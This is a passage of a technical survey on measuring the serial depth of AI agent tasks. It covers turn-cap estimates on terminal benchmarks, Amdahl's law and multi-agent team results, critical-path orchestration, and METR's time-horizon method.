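Before an agent starts, it can't see details such as file contents, software versions and default settings. Let E be the set of starting states that differ only in details the instruction leaves open. A strategy π chooses the commands for each turn from the instruction and the outputs so far, and n_π(e) is the number of turns it needs when the starting state is e. The depth of the task is

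D* = min_π max_{e ∈ E} n_π(e).

The depth of a terminal task is the smallest number of turns that is enough to complete it from every starting state. It counts rounds of interaction, much as adaptive complexity counts rounds of queries.

The agent needs at least one more turn for an error it can't foresee, as in the failed database upgrade described earlier, but not for a detail that a script can look up, such as a port number.

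The work of the task is

W* = min_{a ∈ A} |a|,

where A contains every sequence of commands that completes the task when the agent already knows the starting state. |a| is the number of lines in the sequence, including the lines of any files it writes. An agent that knows the state has nothing to look up, so exploration and recovery from errors add to the depth but not to the work. If a programmer needs ten rounds of testing to find a fault and one line to fix it, the depth is about ten and the work is one.

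### Estimating depth with a turn cap

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real task, because that would require knowing the best possible strategy. Huang and colleagues estimate work by W, the number of lines in the task's reference solution without blank lines and comments. For depth, they add a turn cap to the instruction, advise the agent to batch its commands, and stop it when it reaches the cap. The estimate is the smallest cap T at which a model passes:

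D = min{T : a model passes with at most T turns}.

The turn caps are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first tries each task twice without a cap. If its shorter successful run takes seven turns, for example, it then tries caps of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in order, up to twice each. The depth estimate is the first cap at which it passes, or 10, the next cap above seven, if it fails at all four. GLM-5.3-Flash then tries any caps below that estimate. The task's depth is the smaller of the two results. A depth of 40 therefore means that some run passed within 40 turns but none passed within 20.

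The control tasks described in the first section test whether this method measures interaction depth rather than the number of steps. With a cap of three turns, both measuring models passed the ten independent steps and the ten-step visible chain, but no model passed the six-step encrypted chain. So a chain counts as deep only if the agent has to read each answer, rather than letting a script pass the answers along. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a measuring model would have measured work instead of depth, because it worked through even the independent steps one or two turns at a time. The controls show that the method can separate deep tasks from shallow ones, but not that it gives the right number for depth, because the paper does not report the cap at which a model passes the encrypted chain.

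The estimate also depends on which models are used to measure depth. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks that it tried, usually by one cap. Of the 40 existing tasks that had a depth of at least 5 with DeepSeek alone, 11 dropped below 5. A third model would probably lower some estimates further, and so would future models that know more about the software in advance.

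A model's training can affect how well it performs under a cap on turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns. The trained models did much better when they had plenty of turns, but with few turns the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. In two of the test environments, a trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better action in 43% and 47% of ordinary situations, but in 66% and 67% of situations just after an error. A model that succeeds by repairing its mistakes needs turns for the repairs, and a low cap leaves fewer of them.

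Some turns involve no decision. The software that runs the agent shows at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waits at most 60 seconds for a command to finish. Reading a 50,000-byte log in full therefore takes at least five turns, and a ten-minute installation can take ten turns of waiting. Huang and colleagues count these turns as depth, although they are weak evidence of how long a chain of decisions an agent can manage.

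### Most existing tasks are shallow

Four of the datasets are synthetic (language models generated the tasks). People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks in TerminalWorld-Verified come from recordings of real terminal sessions and were reviewed by people. In the table, all columns after "Solved" cover only solved tasks, and the last three give medians.

| Dataset | Sampled | Solved | Pass within three turns | Depth | Turns without a cap | Lines of solution |
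|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) pass within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten pass in a single turn, so for these tasks a model can write every command before reading any output. Synthetic tasks have longer solutions than human-curated ones (a median of 68 lines versus 17), but they are no deeper. 6% of the synthetic tasks have a depth of 5 or more, compared with 10% of the human-curated tasks.

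Ordinary turn counts are several times larger than these depths. Of the 170 tasks that took DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash between 6 and 10 turns without a cap, 96 have a depth of 1. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 31.5 turns on TMax tasks, and it treats a falling number of turns during training as a sign that a dataset is easy. The paper's own figures give reason to doubt that sign, since Gemini passed 54% of the tasks in each of two other datasets but took 15 turns per run in one and 41 in the other.

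More steps don't always mean more reasoning either. In *CalibForge*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one model on several sets of terminal tasks. On the set with the longest runs, the model took a median of 28 steps and wrote about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per run. On their own set, it took a median of 21 steps but wrote about 5,300 tokens per run.

A benchmark can take many steps and still require very little observation. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found this in ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks. Their script searches containers in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games, and checks only whether the target is there. It solved all 134 games in the unseen test set. Since a programmer can write the whole script in advance, an agent allowed to submit one would need a single turn. The best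 trained agent they tested solved 92% of these games normally. When every observation was blank, it solved 75%, because its list of permitted actions still showed whether the target was present. When they also added decoys to that list, it solved 24%.

The audit by Huang and colleagues gives no depth estimate for tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never passes. This excludes 314 of the 610 synthetic tasks, nearly all from FACET and RST. If all the excluded tasks were deep, the share passed within three turns would be 46% instead of 94%. The sampling also favoured tasks that some model had already passed, so the hardest tasks in several datasets hardly appear.

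*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RST, a set of tasks built by repeatedly extending existing ones. Between the first and the fifteenth round, the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. Successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on the late tasks took more than 100 steps, but without a cap, that length could reflect either the tasks or how the model tends to work. A method that relies on successful runs can't determine whether the late tasks are deep or merely large.

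### Depth and the pass rates of other models

To test whether depth predicts difficulty, Huang and colleagues used published results from 15 leaderboard submissions for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from eight models for TerminalWorld. They calculated a rank partial correlation, which replaces each quantity by its rank and then removes the linear effect of a third quantity. With ρ for an ordinary rank correlation and S for the pass rate, the correlation of depth with pass rate after controlling for work is

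(ρ_SD − ρ_SW ρ_DW) / √((1 − ρ_SW²)(1 − ρ_DW²)).

If deep tasks had lower pass rates only because they contain more work, ρ_SD would equal ρ_SW ρ_DW and the partial correlation would be zero. For example, if work had a correlation of −0.4 with the pass rate and 0.5 with depth, work alone would produce a correlation of −0.2 between depth and the pass rate. An observed correlation of −0.4 would leave a partial correlation of about −0.25.

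| Tasks | Number | Depth and pass rate, controlling for work |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld | 105 | −0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone | 37 | −0.49 |
| The new deep tasks | 52 | −0.29 |

Deeper tasks are harder in all three rows, but the relationship is modest. After controlling for work, depth accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in ranks in the first row, 24% in the second and 8% in the third. The samples are small, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is −0.53 to −0.02 for the new tasks and, by a standard approximation, roughly −0.7 to −0.2 for Terminal-Bench alone.

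After controlling for depth, the number of turns is almost uncorrelated with the pass rate. The partial correlation is +0.06 on the 105 tasks from the two human-curated sets, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.26. The difficulty labels that pipelines assign to synthetic tasks are little better, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. Ratings by the people who wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks reach −0.46, and they tend to be higher for deeper tasks. Nine of the 11 tasks rated hard have a depth of at least 2, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium.

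Depth mattered mainly in tasks that also had more work. Huang and colleagues split the human-curated tasks at a depth of 2 and at the median amount of work, then ranked the tasks within each dataset by pass rate, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. Tasks high in both depth and work had an average rank of 0.29, while the other three groups averaged between 0.53 and 0.59. Tasks high in only one were thus no harder, on average, than tasks low in both. The partial correlation of −0.31 is therefore an average over tasks where depth seems to matter and tasks where it hardly does.

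This result covers a narrow range of task sizes and depths. The median solution in these sets is only 17 lines long, so a 30-line solution counts as large, and most of the deeper tasks need only two or three turns. Work alone could still make a task hard. A task with hundreds of independent operations gives an agent hundreds of chances to make an error, and the late RST tasks became very hard as their solutions grew, although their depth may have grown too.

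The number of lines is also a rough measure of work. One line may install a package, while another may contain an intricate search pattern that takes an hour to get right. Counting tokens or characters instead gives almost the same ranking of tasks, so formatting makes little difference, but these counts also measure a script's length rather than the effort of writing it. Controlling for line count therefore removes only part of the effect of work, and some of the remaining correlation with depth may come from work that the line count misses.

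A more serious problem is that the method measures depth by whether models succeed. A model that writes a faulty script needs another turn to fix it, even if the environment was entirely predictable. A task that is hard for any reason may therefore get a high depth estimate, and other models will tend to fail it for the same reason. The task authors' ratings don't resolve this, because people would also call such a task hard.

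Huang and colleagues checked for one form of the problem, in which a model fails twice by bad luck at a cap that is high enough. They repeated the analysis on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both runs without a cap. The correlations strengthened to −0.43 for the human-curated sets and −0.39 for the new tasks, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them. But this check does not exclude tasks that a model passes reliably by making mistakes and correcting them. A better test would be to give the agent, in advance, the details that the instruction leaves open. If the depth estimate then fell to one or two turns, that would mean most of the depth came from the environment. If it stayed high, that would mean the model needed the turns to correct its own errors.

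### Building tasks that are both deep and large

The 105 new tasks get their depth from real software that behaves in unexpected ways. Huang and colleagues collected 136 software environments, mostly from TerminalWorld, and preferred uncommon programs with several interacting components. In each environment, a language model agent explored the system and planned a single goal in several segments, usually six. For each segment, the agent wrote the instruction, did the work itself, and then wrote the reference solution and automatic checks.

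Every segment has a key step where the usual method fails in this environment, and an agent can discover this only by running the commands. The next segment depends on a result that doesn't exist until the key step is done. The last segment changes the whole system, for example by moving it to a new directory, and all earlier results must still work afterwards. The evaluated agent receives one segment at a time, and its run ends at the first segment it fails.

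In one task, the agent has to configure and build a VPN plugin from source, make it work with the installed version of another program, pack it into an archive, turn the archive into a software package, and then move the whole installation. An ordinary archive unpacks without error, but the plugin then fails in its new location because some files contain absolute paths to the old one. The task has a depth of 40, and its reference solution has 162 lines.

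A task entered the set if its reference solution passed all the checks in a fresh copy of the environment. Of the 136 tasks, 105 qualified, at a cost of about $1.08 per accepted task. To test whether the segments depend on each other, the researchers removed key steps from the reference solutions. The checks for the altered segment then failed in 99% of cases, and the next segment failed in 84%, so about one link in six was not a strict dependency.

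DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the tasks, 44 of which have a depth of 40 or more. Waiting for slow commands probably explains only some of this depth, since a typical successful run took about 45 turns in less than 13 minutes, which leaves time for at most a dozen full one-minute waits. The software itself doesn't make the tasks deep. Thirty-five of the environments have an original task with a measurable depth, and 26 of those originals can be solved in a single turn, whereas all 35 new tasks need more than ten. But the new tasks also have longer solutions, with a median of 324 lines instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't separate depth from the amount of work.

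Six models tried every task twice without a cap:

| Model | Runs passed | Average share of segments passed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% | 46 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% | 26 |

The scores exclude tasks without a valid result, mostly because a provider's safety system refused the request. This affected 15 tasks for Claude and 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the small gap between their scores means little. The six models don't include GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are not an upper limit for models of late 2026.

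Among runs that reached a given segment, the average chance of passing it ranges from 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 88% for Claude. The chance of passing all six segments ranges from 16% to 47%. As with the per-step error rates discussed earlier, the gap would widen just as much over six unrelated segments if one failure ended the run.

Many failures had more to do with careless habits than with long chains of decisions. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted their work within three turns without checking it in 18% and 20% of runs, respectively. In one case, GPT-6 Luna sent five commands at once. The first asked for confirmation and took the following commands as the answer, and the model ended the segment without reading the output. GLM-5.3-Flash also crashed its terminal session in 13% of runs, often by turning on a setting that closes the session after any error. MiMo-V2.6-Flash ran out of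 time or turns in a third of its runs.

### Merging the segments

Giving an agent the segments one at a time could itself add turns, because the agent can't start on an instruction it hasn't seen. Huang and colleagues therefore merged the segments of each of 25 randomly chosen tasks into a single instruction and measured depth again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They report that depth did not decrease for 17 of the 25 tasks (68%).

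That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the model failed 9 of the 17 tasks even at the original cap. Those failures may mean that the merged task needs more turns, or just that a long instruction is harder to follow. The model passed the other 8 at the original cap but not at the next lower one. Of the 16 merged tasks that the model passed, half had a lower depth than before; seven dropped by one cap, for example from 40 to 20, and one dropped by two. Delivering a task in segments probably adds some turns, but it can't account for most of the depth, because six segments require only six turns and no merged task that passed fell by more than two caps.

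### Training on deep tasks

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 4,941 samples from 1,272 runs of the new tasks raised its pass rate from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on OpenThoughts-TBLite, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks give the whole instruction at once, so the improvement carried over to tasks that aren't split into segments.

The experiment doesn't show that depth caused the improvement, because it did not compare against the same amount of training on shallow tasks. Shallow tasks can also help. Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on TMax, where every solved task in the audit passed within three turns, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. The models and training methods differ too much to compare the sizes of the two gains. Terminal-Bench may also be a poor test of whether training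 on deep tasks helps, since 89% of the solved tasks that Huang and colleagues sampled from version 2.0 need no more than three turns. They did not report how the fine-tuned model performs on deep tasks it had not seen in training.

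## Dividing serial tasks among parallel agents

A turn cap measures depth with a single agent. Researchers can also look for depth by giving a task to several agents and checking whether they finish sooner or do better than one. Extra agents can take over work outside the longest dependent chain, but they can't shorten the chain. If adding agents doesn't help, the task may therefore be deep. This test is indirect, because extra agents may also fail to help for other reasons, such as the effort of keeping one another informed.

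### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits what extra processors can do. Suppose one worker needs T hours for a task, and a fraction f of that time goes to work that nobody can divide. With p workers, this serial part still takes fT hours, while the rest takes (1 − f)T/p. The speedup is the time for one worker divided by the time for p workers:

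speedup = T / (fT + (1 − f)T/p) = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/p).

As p grows, the speedup approaches 1/f. Take a ten-hour task with four serial hours, so that f = 0.4:

| Agents | Serial part | Divided part | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 1.67 |
| 6 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 |
| 60 | 4 hours | 0.1 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.44 |

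No number of agents can achieve a speedup above 2.5.

*Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) points out that the formula assumes the serial and parallel parts never run at the same time, so it can underestimate the speedup. Suppose a task has twenty one-hour subtasks. Ten form a chain and ten are independent. With f = 0.5, Amdahl's formula gives two agents a speedup of 1.33, which means they finish in 15 hours. But one agent can work through the chain while the other does the independent subtasks, so they can finish in ten hours. The bound on parallel time from the first section, which uses only work and depth, gives the right answer here.

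Neither formula includes the cost of coordination. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) treats Amdahl's law as a special case of the Universal Scalability Law,

speedup = p / (1 + α(p − 1) + βp(p − 1)),

where α is the serial fraction and β reflects the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the speedup is 2.8 for five workers, peaks at about 2.9 for seven, and falls to 1.9 for twenty. The serial fraction is the same throughout, so a team that slows down as it grows has not necessarily run into a long chain.

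### Twenty subtasks with different dependencies

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Every task had twenty programming subtasks, and the dependencies between them varied, as in the best experiments on single agents. Eighteen subtasks were independent in the parallel version, ten formed a chain in the mixed version, and sixteen depended on each other in the serial version.

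When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on the parallel version and very little on the serial one. On serial tasks, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. On parallel tasks, the typical speedup was about 2.2, well below the limit of 3.6 that Amdahl's formula gives for five agents.

Teams that had to divide the work themselves did much worse. Their median speedup was 0.88, so they were usually slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files or started subtasks before the prerequisites were ready, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. With fixed assignments, a slow agent could hold up the others, but this was a smaller drawback.

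This is good evidence that dependencies limit how much time a team can save, but not that they make a task harder to complete, because the main outcome measured was time.

### 260 combinations of models, teams and benchmarks

The most widely relevant results on success come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually of three agents:

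- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without checking or voting.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and reviews the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

The researchers tested nine models on four benchmarks and eight on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent system. They gave all systems the same prompts and tools and aimed to match total computation. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as −50%.

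| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Reported changes with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Workbench | Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

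The average change was close to zero (−0.3%), but it varied widely between tasks. On Finance Agent, a centralised team can have one agent read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effects on operations. On PlanCraft, where an agent has to find a recipe and arrange materials in the right order, every kind of team did much worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each task can be divided.

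They also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the underlying model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation on combinations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A model with only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. None of the predictors measures how a task's steps depend on each other.

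The full model picked the best kind of system for 87% of left-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. But these combinations came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit the model. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer language models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three, but centralised or decentralised teams did. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show how well the model would choose for a new kind of task.

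### What caused the losses on PlanCraft

The sequential structure of a task can't by itself explain losses of 39% to 70% relative to a single agent. When every step depends on the one before it, extra agents don't help, but a team could still match a single agent by letting one member do all the work while the others wait. The losses must therefore come from how the team divided the work or from the overhead of dividing it.

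The published example also has a short chain. A single agent crafts a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the item. In the team's version, one agent researches the recipe, another checks an inventory that everyone can already see, and a third crafts the wall. Only the third agent's work is necessary. The example shows a small task being divided needlessly more than it shows an obstacle created by depth.

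One rival explanation is that team members had too few iterations. To match total computation, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer iterations than a single agent. The single agent could take up to ten, while members of centralised and decentralised teams had three per round. If one agent has to carry out most of a chain, a third of the budget may not be enough. Depth would then matter, but only because the experiment divided a fixed budget among agents that couldn't share the work.

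It is also unclear how well the budgets matched. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often across all benchmarks (46.3% and 46.6%), yet the paper reports less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the teams. If both had used the same number of tokens, their success rates per 1,000 tokens would be nearly the same. Centralised teams also took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

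Coordination messages use up tokens and pass on only a summary of what each agent knows. Both effects could hurt a team on PlanCraft, where an agent has to keep track of its materials. But independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages while they work, had the largest loss. Their loss more likely comes from the smaller budget per agent and the lack of any check on the combined output.

The high single-agent score on PlanCraft is another possible cause of the teams' losses there. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams add little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and PlanCraft is above that level. But the single-agent score is even higher on Workbench, where team results ranged from an 11% loss to a small gain. Something about PlanCraft, or about how these teams handled it, must account for the rest of the losses.

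The other benchmarks don't show whether sequential dependence makes teams perform worse. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score meant to reflect sequential dependence, but they based it partly on how much teams had hurt performance, so it can't independently explain those losses. The score is also nearly the same for the benchmarks at the two extremes of team performance, Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). Most of the evidence that sequence causes the losses therefore comes from a single benchmark. A better test would give teams tasks that require equal work but have different dependencies, and would give every agent the full history and as many turns as a single agent gets.

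### Dependencies within an agent's run

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a graph, in which one step depends on another if removing the earlier step would make the later action clearly worse. The paper proposes handing work to a subagent at bridge edges, which are links whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts, because only one result has to cross from one part to the other.

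The advantage of dividing a serial task is that each agent has a shorter context. Suppose an agent has to keep all earlier steps in context at every step of a 40-step run. Summed over the run, that comes to 780 earlier steps. If a second agent takes over after step 20 and receives only one result, each half contributes 190, and keeping that result in context for the remaining 20 steps adds 20, for a total of 400. The agents don't have to work in parallel to get this saving. In Yuan and colleagues' SAIGE method, the parent agent waits while its subagent works.

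Bridge edges measure how easily a run can be split, not how deep it is. The star and path graphs in FuncBenchGen differ greatly in depth, yet all nine links in each are bridges.

Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three existing team methods. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
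| NL2Repo (writing a whole code repository) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. Existing team methods did worse than a single agent on both programming benchmarks and mostly better on the other two. On Terminal-Bench they did 7% to 12% worse in relative terms, a much smaller loss than on PlanCraft.

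To explain the pattern, Yuan and colleagues drew a dependency matrix for one run from Terminal-Bench and one from AgentIF-OneDay. A filled cell means a later step would fail or need a retry without the output of an earlier one. Many steps in the Terminal-Bench run depended on results from much earlier steps, while most steps in the AgentIF-OneDay run, an everyday task, depended only on the step just before.

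They take the second pattern as a sign that large parts of the run could proceed separately. But a run in which every step depends on the previous one is also a chain, which has the greatest possible depth for its length. The matrices are better evidence of how much history each step needs. An agent that takes over the terminal run halfway through will probably lack some result from much earlier, while one that takes over the everyday task may need only the latest result. This suggests that teams' difficulties are better explained by lost context than by depth, though two runs are too few to represent two benchmarks.

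The same explanation fits a failure on Terminal-Bench, where agents had to compile the game Doom to run inside a simulated processor. The agent that configured the build didn't receive the simulator's memory layout, which another step had already revealed, so it kept adjusting the wrong settings while a second agent kept rebuilding and testing. The task required no more serial steps than it would have for a single agent, but dividing the work left one agent without information it needed.

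### More agents and more time saved

*SwarmBench*, by Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), tests how well a model can organise other agents. The model acts as an orchestrator, which has to divide the task, choose subagents from a pool of smaller models and combine their results. It can't use tools or solve the task itself. The benchmark has 400 samples from eight kinds of task, including batch downloads, competition mathematics and web research.

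Gao and colleagues measured the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the actual time. Running more subagents at once did not always produce a larger speedup. Kimi-K2.5 ran the most but had no larger a speedup than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with a moderate number. All the orchestrators faced the same tasks, so the differences came from how they organised the work. A failure to save time can therefore result from a weak orchestrator as easily as from a long chain of serial steps.

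Gao and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each orchestrator divided tasks, assigned them and merged the results. Merging received the lowest ratings overall. A final merge has to wait for the subagents' results, so it adds a step to the longest chain even when the subtasks are independent.

SwarmBench can't show how much most models gain from having a team, because most of its orchestrators have no single-agent score. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has both scores, did better as an orchestrator than alone on mathematics (44% against 32%) but worse on batch downloads (34% against 40%), even though downloading separate files is far easier to divide among agents. With about 50 samples per task, these gaps could be due to chance. They could also reflect the abilities of other models the orchestrator could call on.

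In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web development tasks, such as building an online shop. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, so about eight seems to be the ideal team size for these tasks.

Average token use per agent was lowest with eight agents, but total use rose with every increase in team size, so the minimum doesn't show that eight is the best team size. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 400,000 between them, the average per agent halves while the total quadruples. The measure also ignores quality and speed, and all the runs used one model, a version of Kimi K2. Since Wu and colleagues didn't vary the dependencies between subtasks, we can't infer from the minimum at eight how deep the tasks were.

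### Critical paths in agent teams

Some developers now try to shorten the longest chain of calls in a team's workflow, known as its critical path. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, define its length as

T = max over paths of Σ t(o),

where t(o) is the time taken by call o and the sum runs over the calls on one path. Cost adds up over all calls, but only the critical path determines how long the user waits.

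LAMaS learns which calls to make for each question. During training, it penalises each call for delay in proportion to w(o) = ℓ(o)/T, where ℓ(o) is the length of the longest path through that call and T is the length of the critical path, the longest path overall. Suppose a 10-second call and a 6-second call run at the same time, and a 5-second call needs both results. The critical path takes 15 seconds and includes the 10-second and 5-second calls, so each has a weight of 1. The longest path through the 6-second call takes 11 seconds, so its weight is 11/15, or about 0.73. A second component can stop the system from starting further calls once the early answers agree.

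On GSM8K, LAMaS shortened the critical path a great deal without losing accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per question | Tokens on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 89.0% | 6.9 seconds | 331 |
| LAMaS | 93.7% | 11.7 seconds | 622 |
| MaAS, an earlier team method | 93.4% | 48.1 seconds | 2,501 |
| AgentDropout, another team method | 93.1% | 81.2 seconds | 4,098 |

The questions were the same in every row, so their minimum depth can't have changed. The critical path depends on the workflow that each system used. A successful run's critical path is an upper limit on the task's minimum depth, provided that both are counted in the same units, but a shorter chain might also have worked.

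*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) applies the idea to research agents and counts steps instead of seconds. Its "critical steps" are the main agent's tool calls plus those of the longest subagent branch in each parallel batch. Suppose the main agent makes 6 calls, three of which start parallel subagents that take 4, 5 and 21 steps. The total work is 36 steps, the critical path is 27, and the ideal speedup is 36/27 = 1.33. If the main agent starts a fourth subagent that takes 9 steps and finds nothing new, the total work rises to 46 steps and the critical path to 28. The speedup rises to 1.64 even though the run is one step longer. The paper therefore reports speedup alongside answer quality and total tokens, and doesn't use it as a reward in training.

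Moonshot AI rewarded parallel work when it trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The reward combined task success with one bonus for real speedup and another for subagents that finished their work. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that the orchestrator couldn't keep earning reward by starting needless subagents.

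All these measures, like the dependency graphs in *GRADE*, describe a system's run rather than the minimum depth of its task. A single step may also contain a script that runs thousands of sequential calculations, so the number of critical steps is closer to interaction depth than to computational depth.

### What resistance to division implies for one agent

A task that a team can't speed up isn't necessarily hard for one agent. The clue hunt is as hard to divide as a task can be, but an agent that solves every riddle will finish it. In Kim and colleagues' results, single agents did better on PlanCraft, where teams lost the most, than on Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

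If several agents with separate contexts succeed at a task where one agent fails, and together use no more computation, the single agent probably failed because its context held too much material or because it could not explore enough options. If the team does no better, the cause is harder to identify, because it could be a long chain of dependent steps, poor coordination or a step that none of the agents can do.

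Parallel agents can also make a chain of steps more likely to succeed without shortening it, as voting on each move did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Extra agents can therefore still help with a task that is hard to divide if they check each step.

How hard a task is to divide among agents is a better guide to how long it will take than to whether an agent can complete it. If a task needs 200 two-minute turns in sequence, adding agents won't get it done in an hour, even if a single agent would complete it every time.

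## Human working time and other predictors of success

The most widely used predictor of whether an AI agent can do a task is how long the task takes a person. METR's time horizons use this measure, and it predicts success on software tasks well. Serial depth is useful to a forecaster only if it improves on predictions made from human time alone.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method, which has four steps:

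1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An agent tries every task several times, and METR records each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The fit chooses the values of h and β.
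4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is h itself, because σ(0) = ½.

The slope β measures how strongly success depends on human time. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, this gives the following success rates:

| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
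|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same curve puts the agent's 80% horizon at 24 minutes. The half-life models discussed earlier fit different curves to METR's data.

The original 170 tasks take people between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates across these tasks.

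A predictor can do that well over such a wide range and still be of little use for comparing two tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Depth might explain some of these differences, but so might many other properties of the tasks.

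### The latest horizons and their limits

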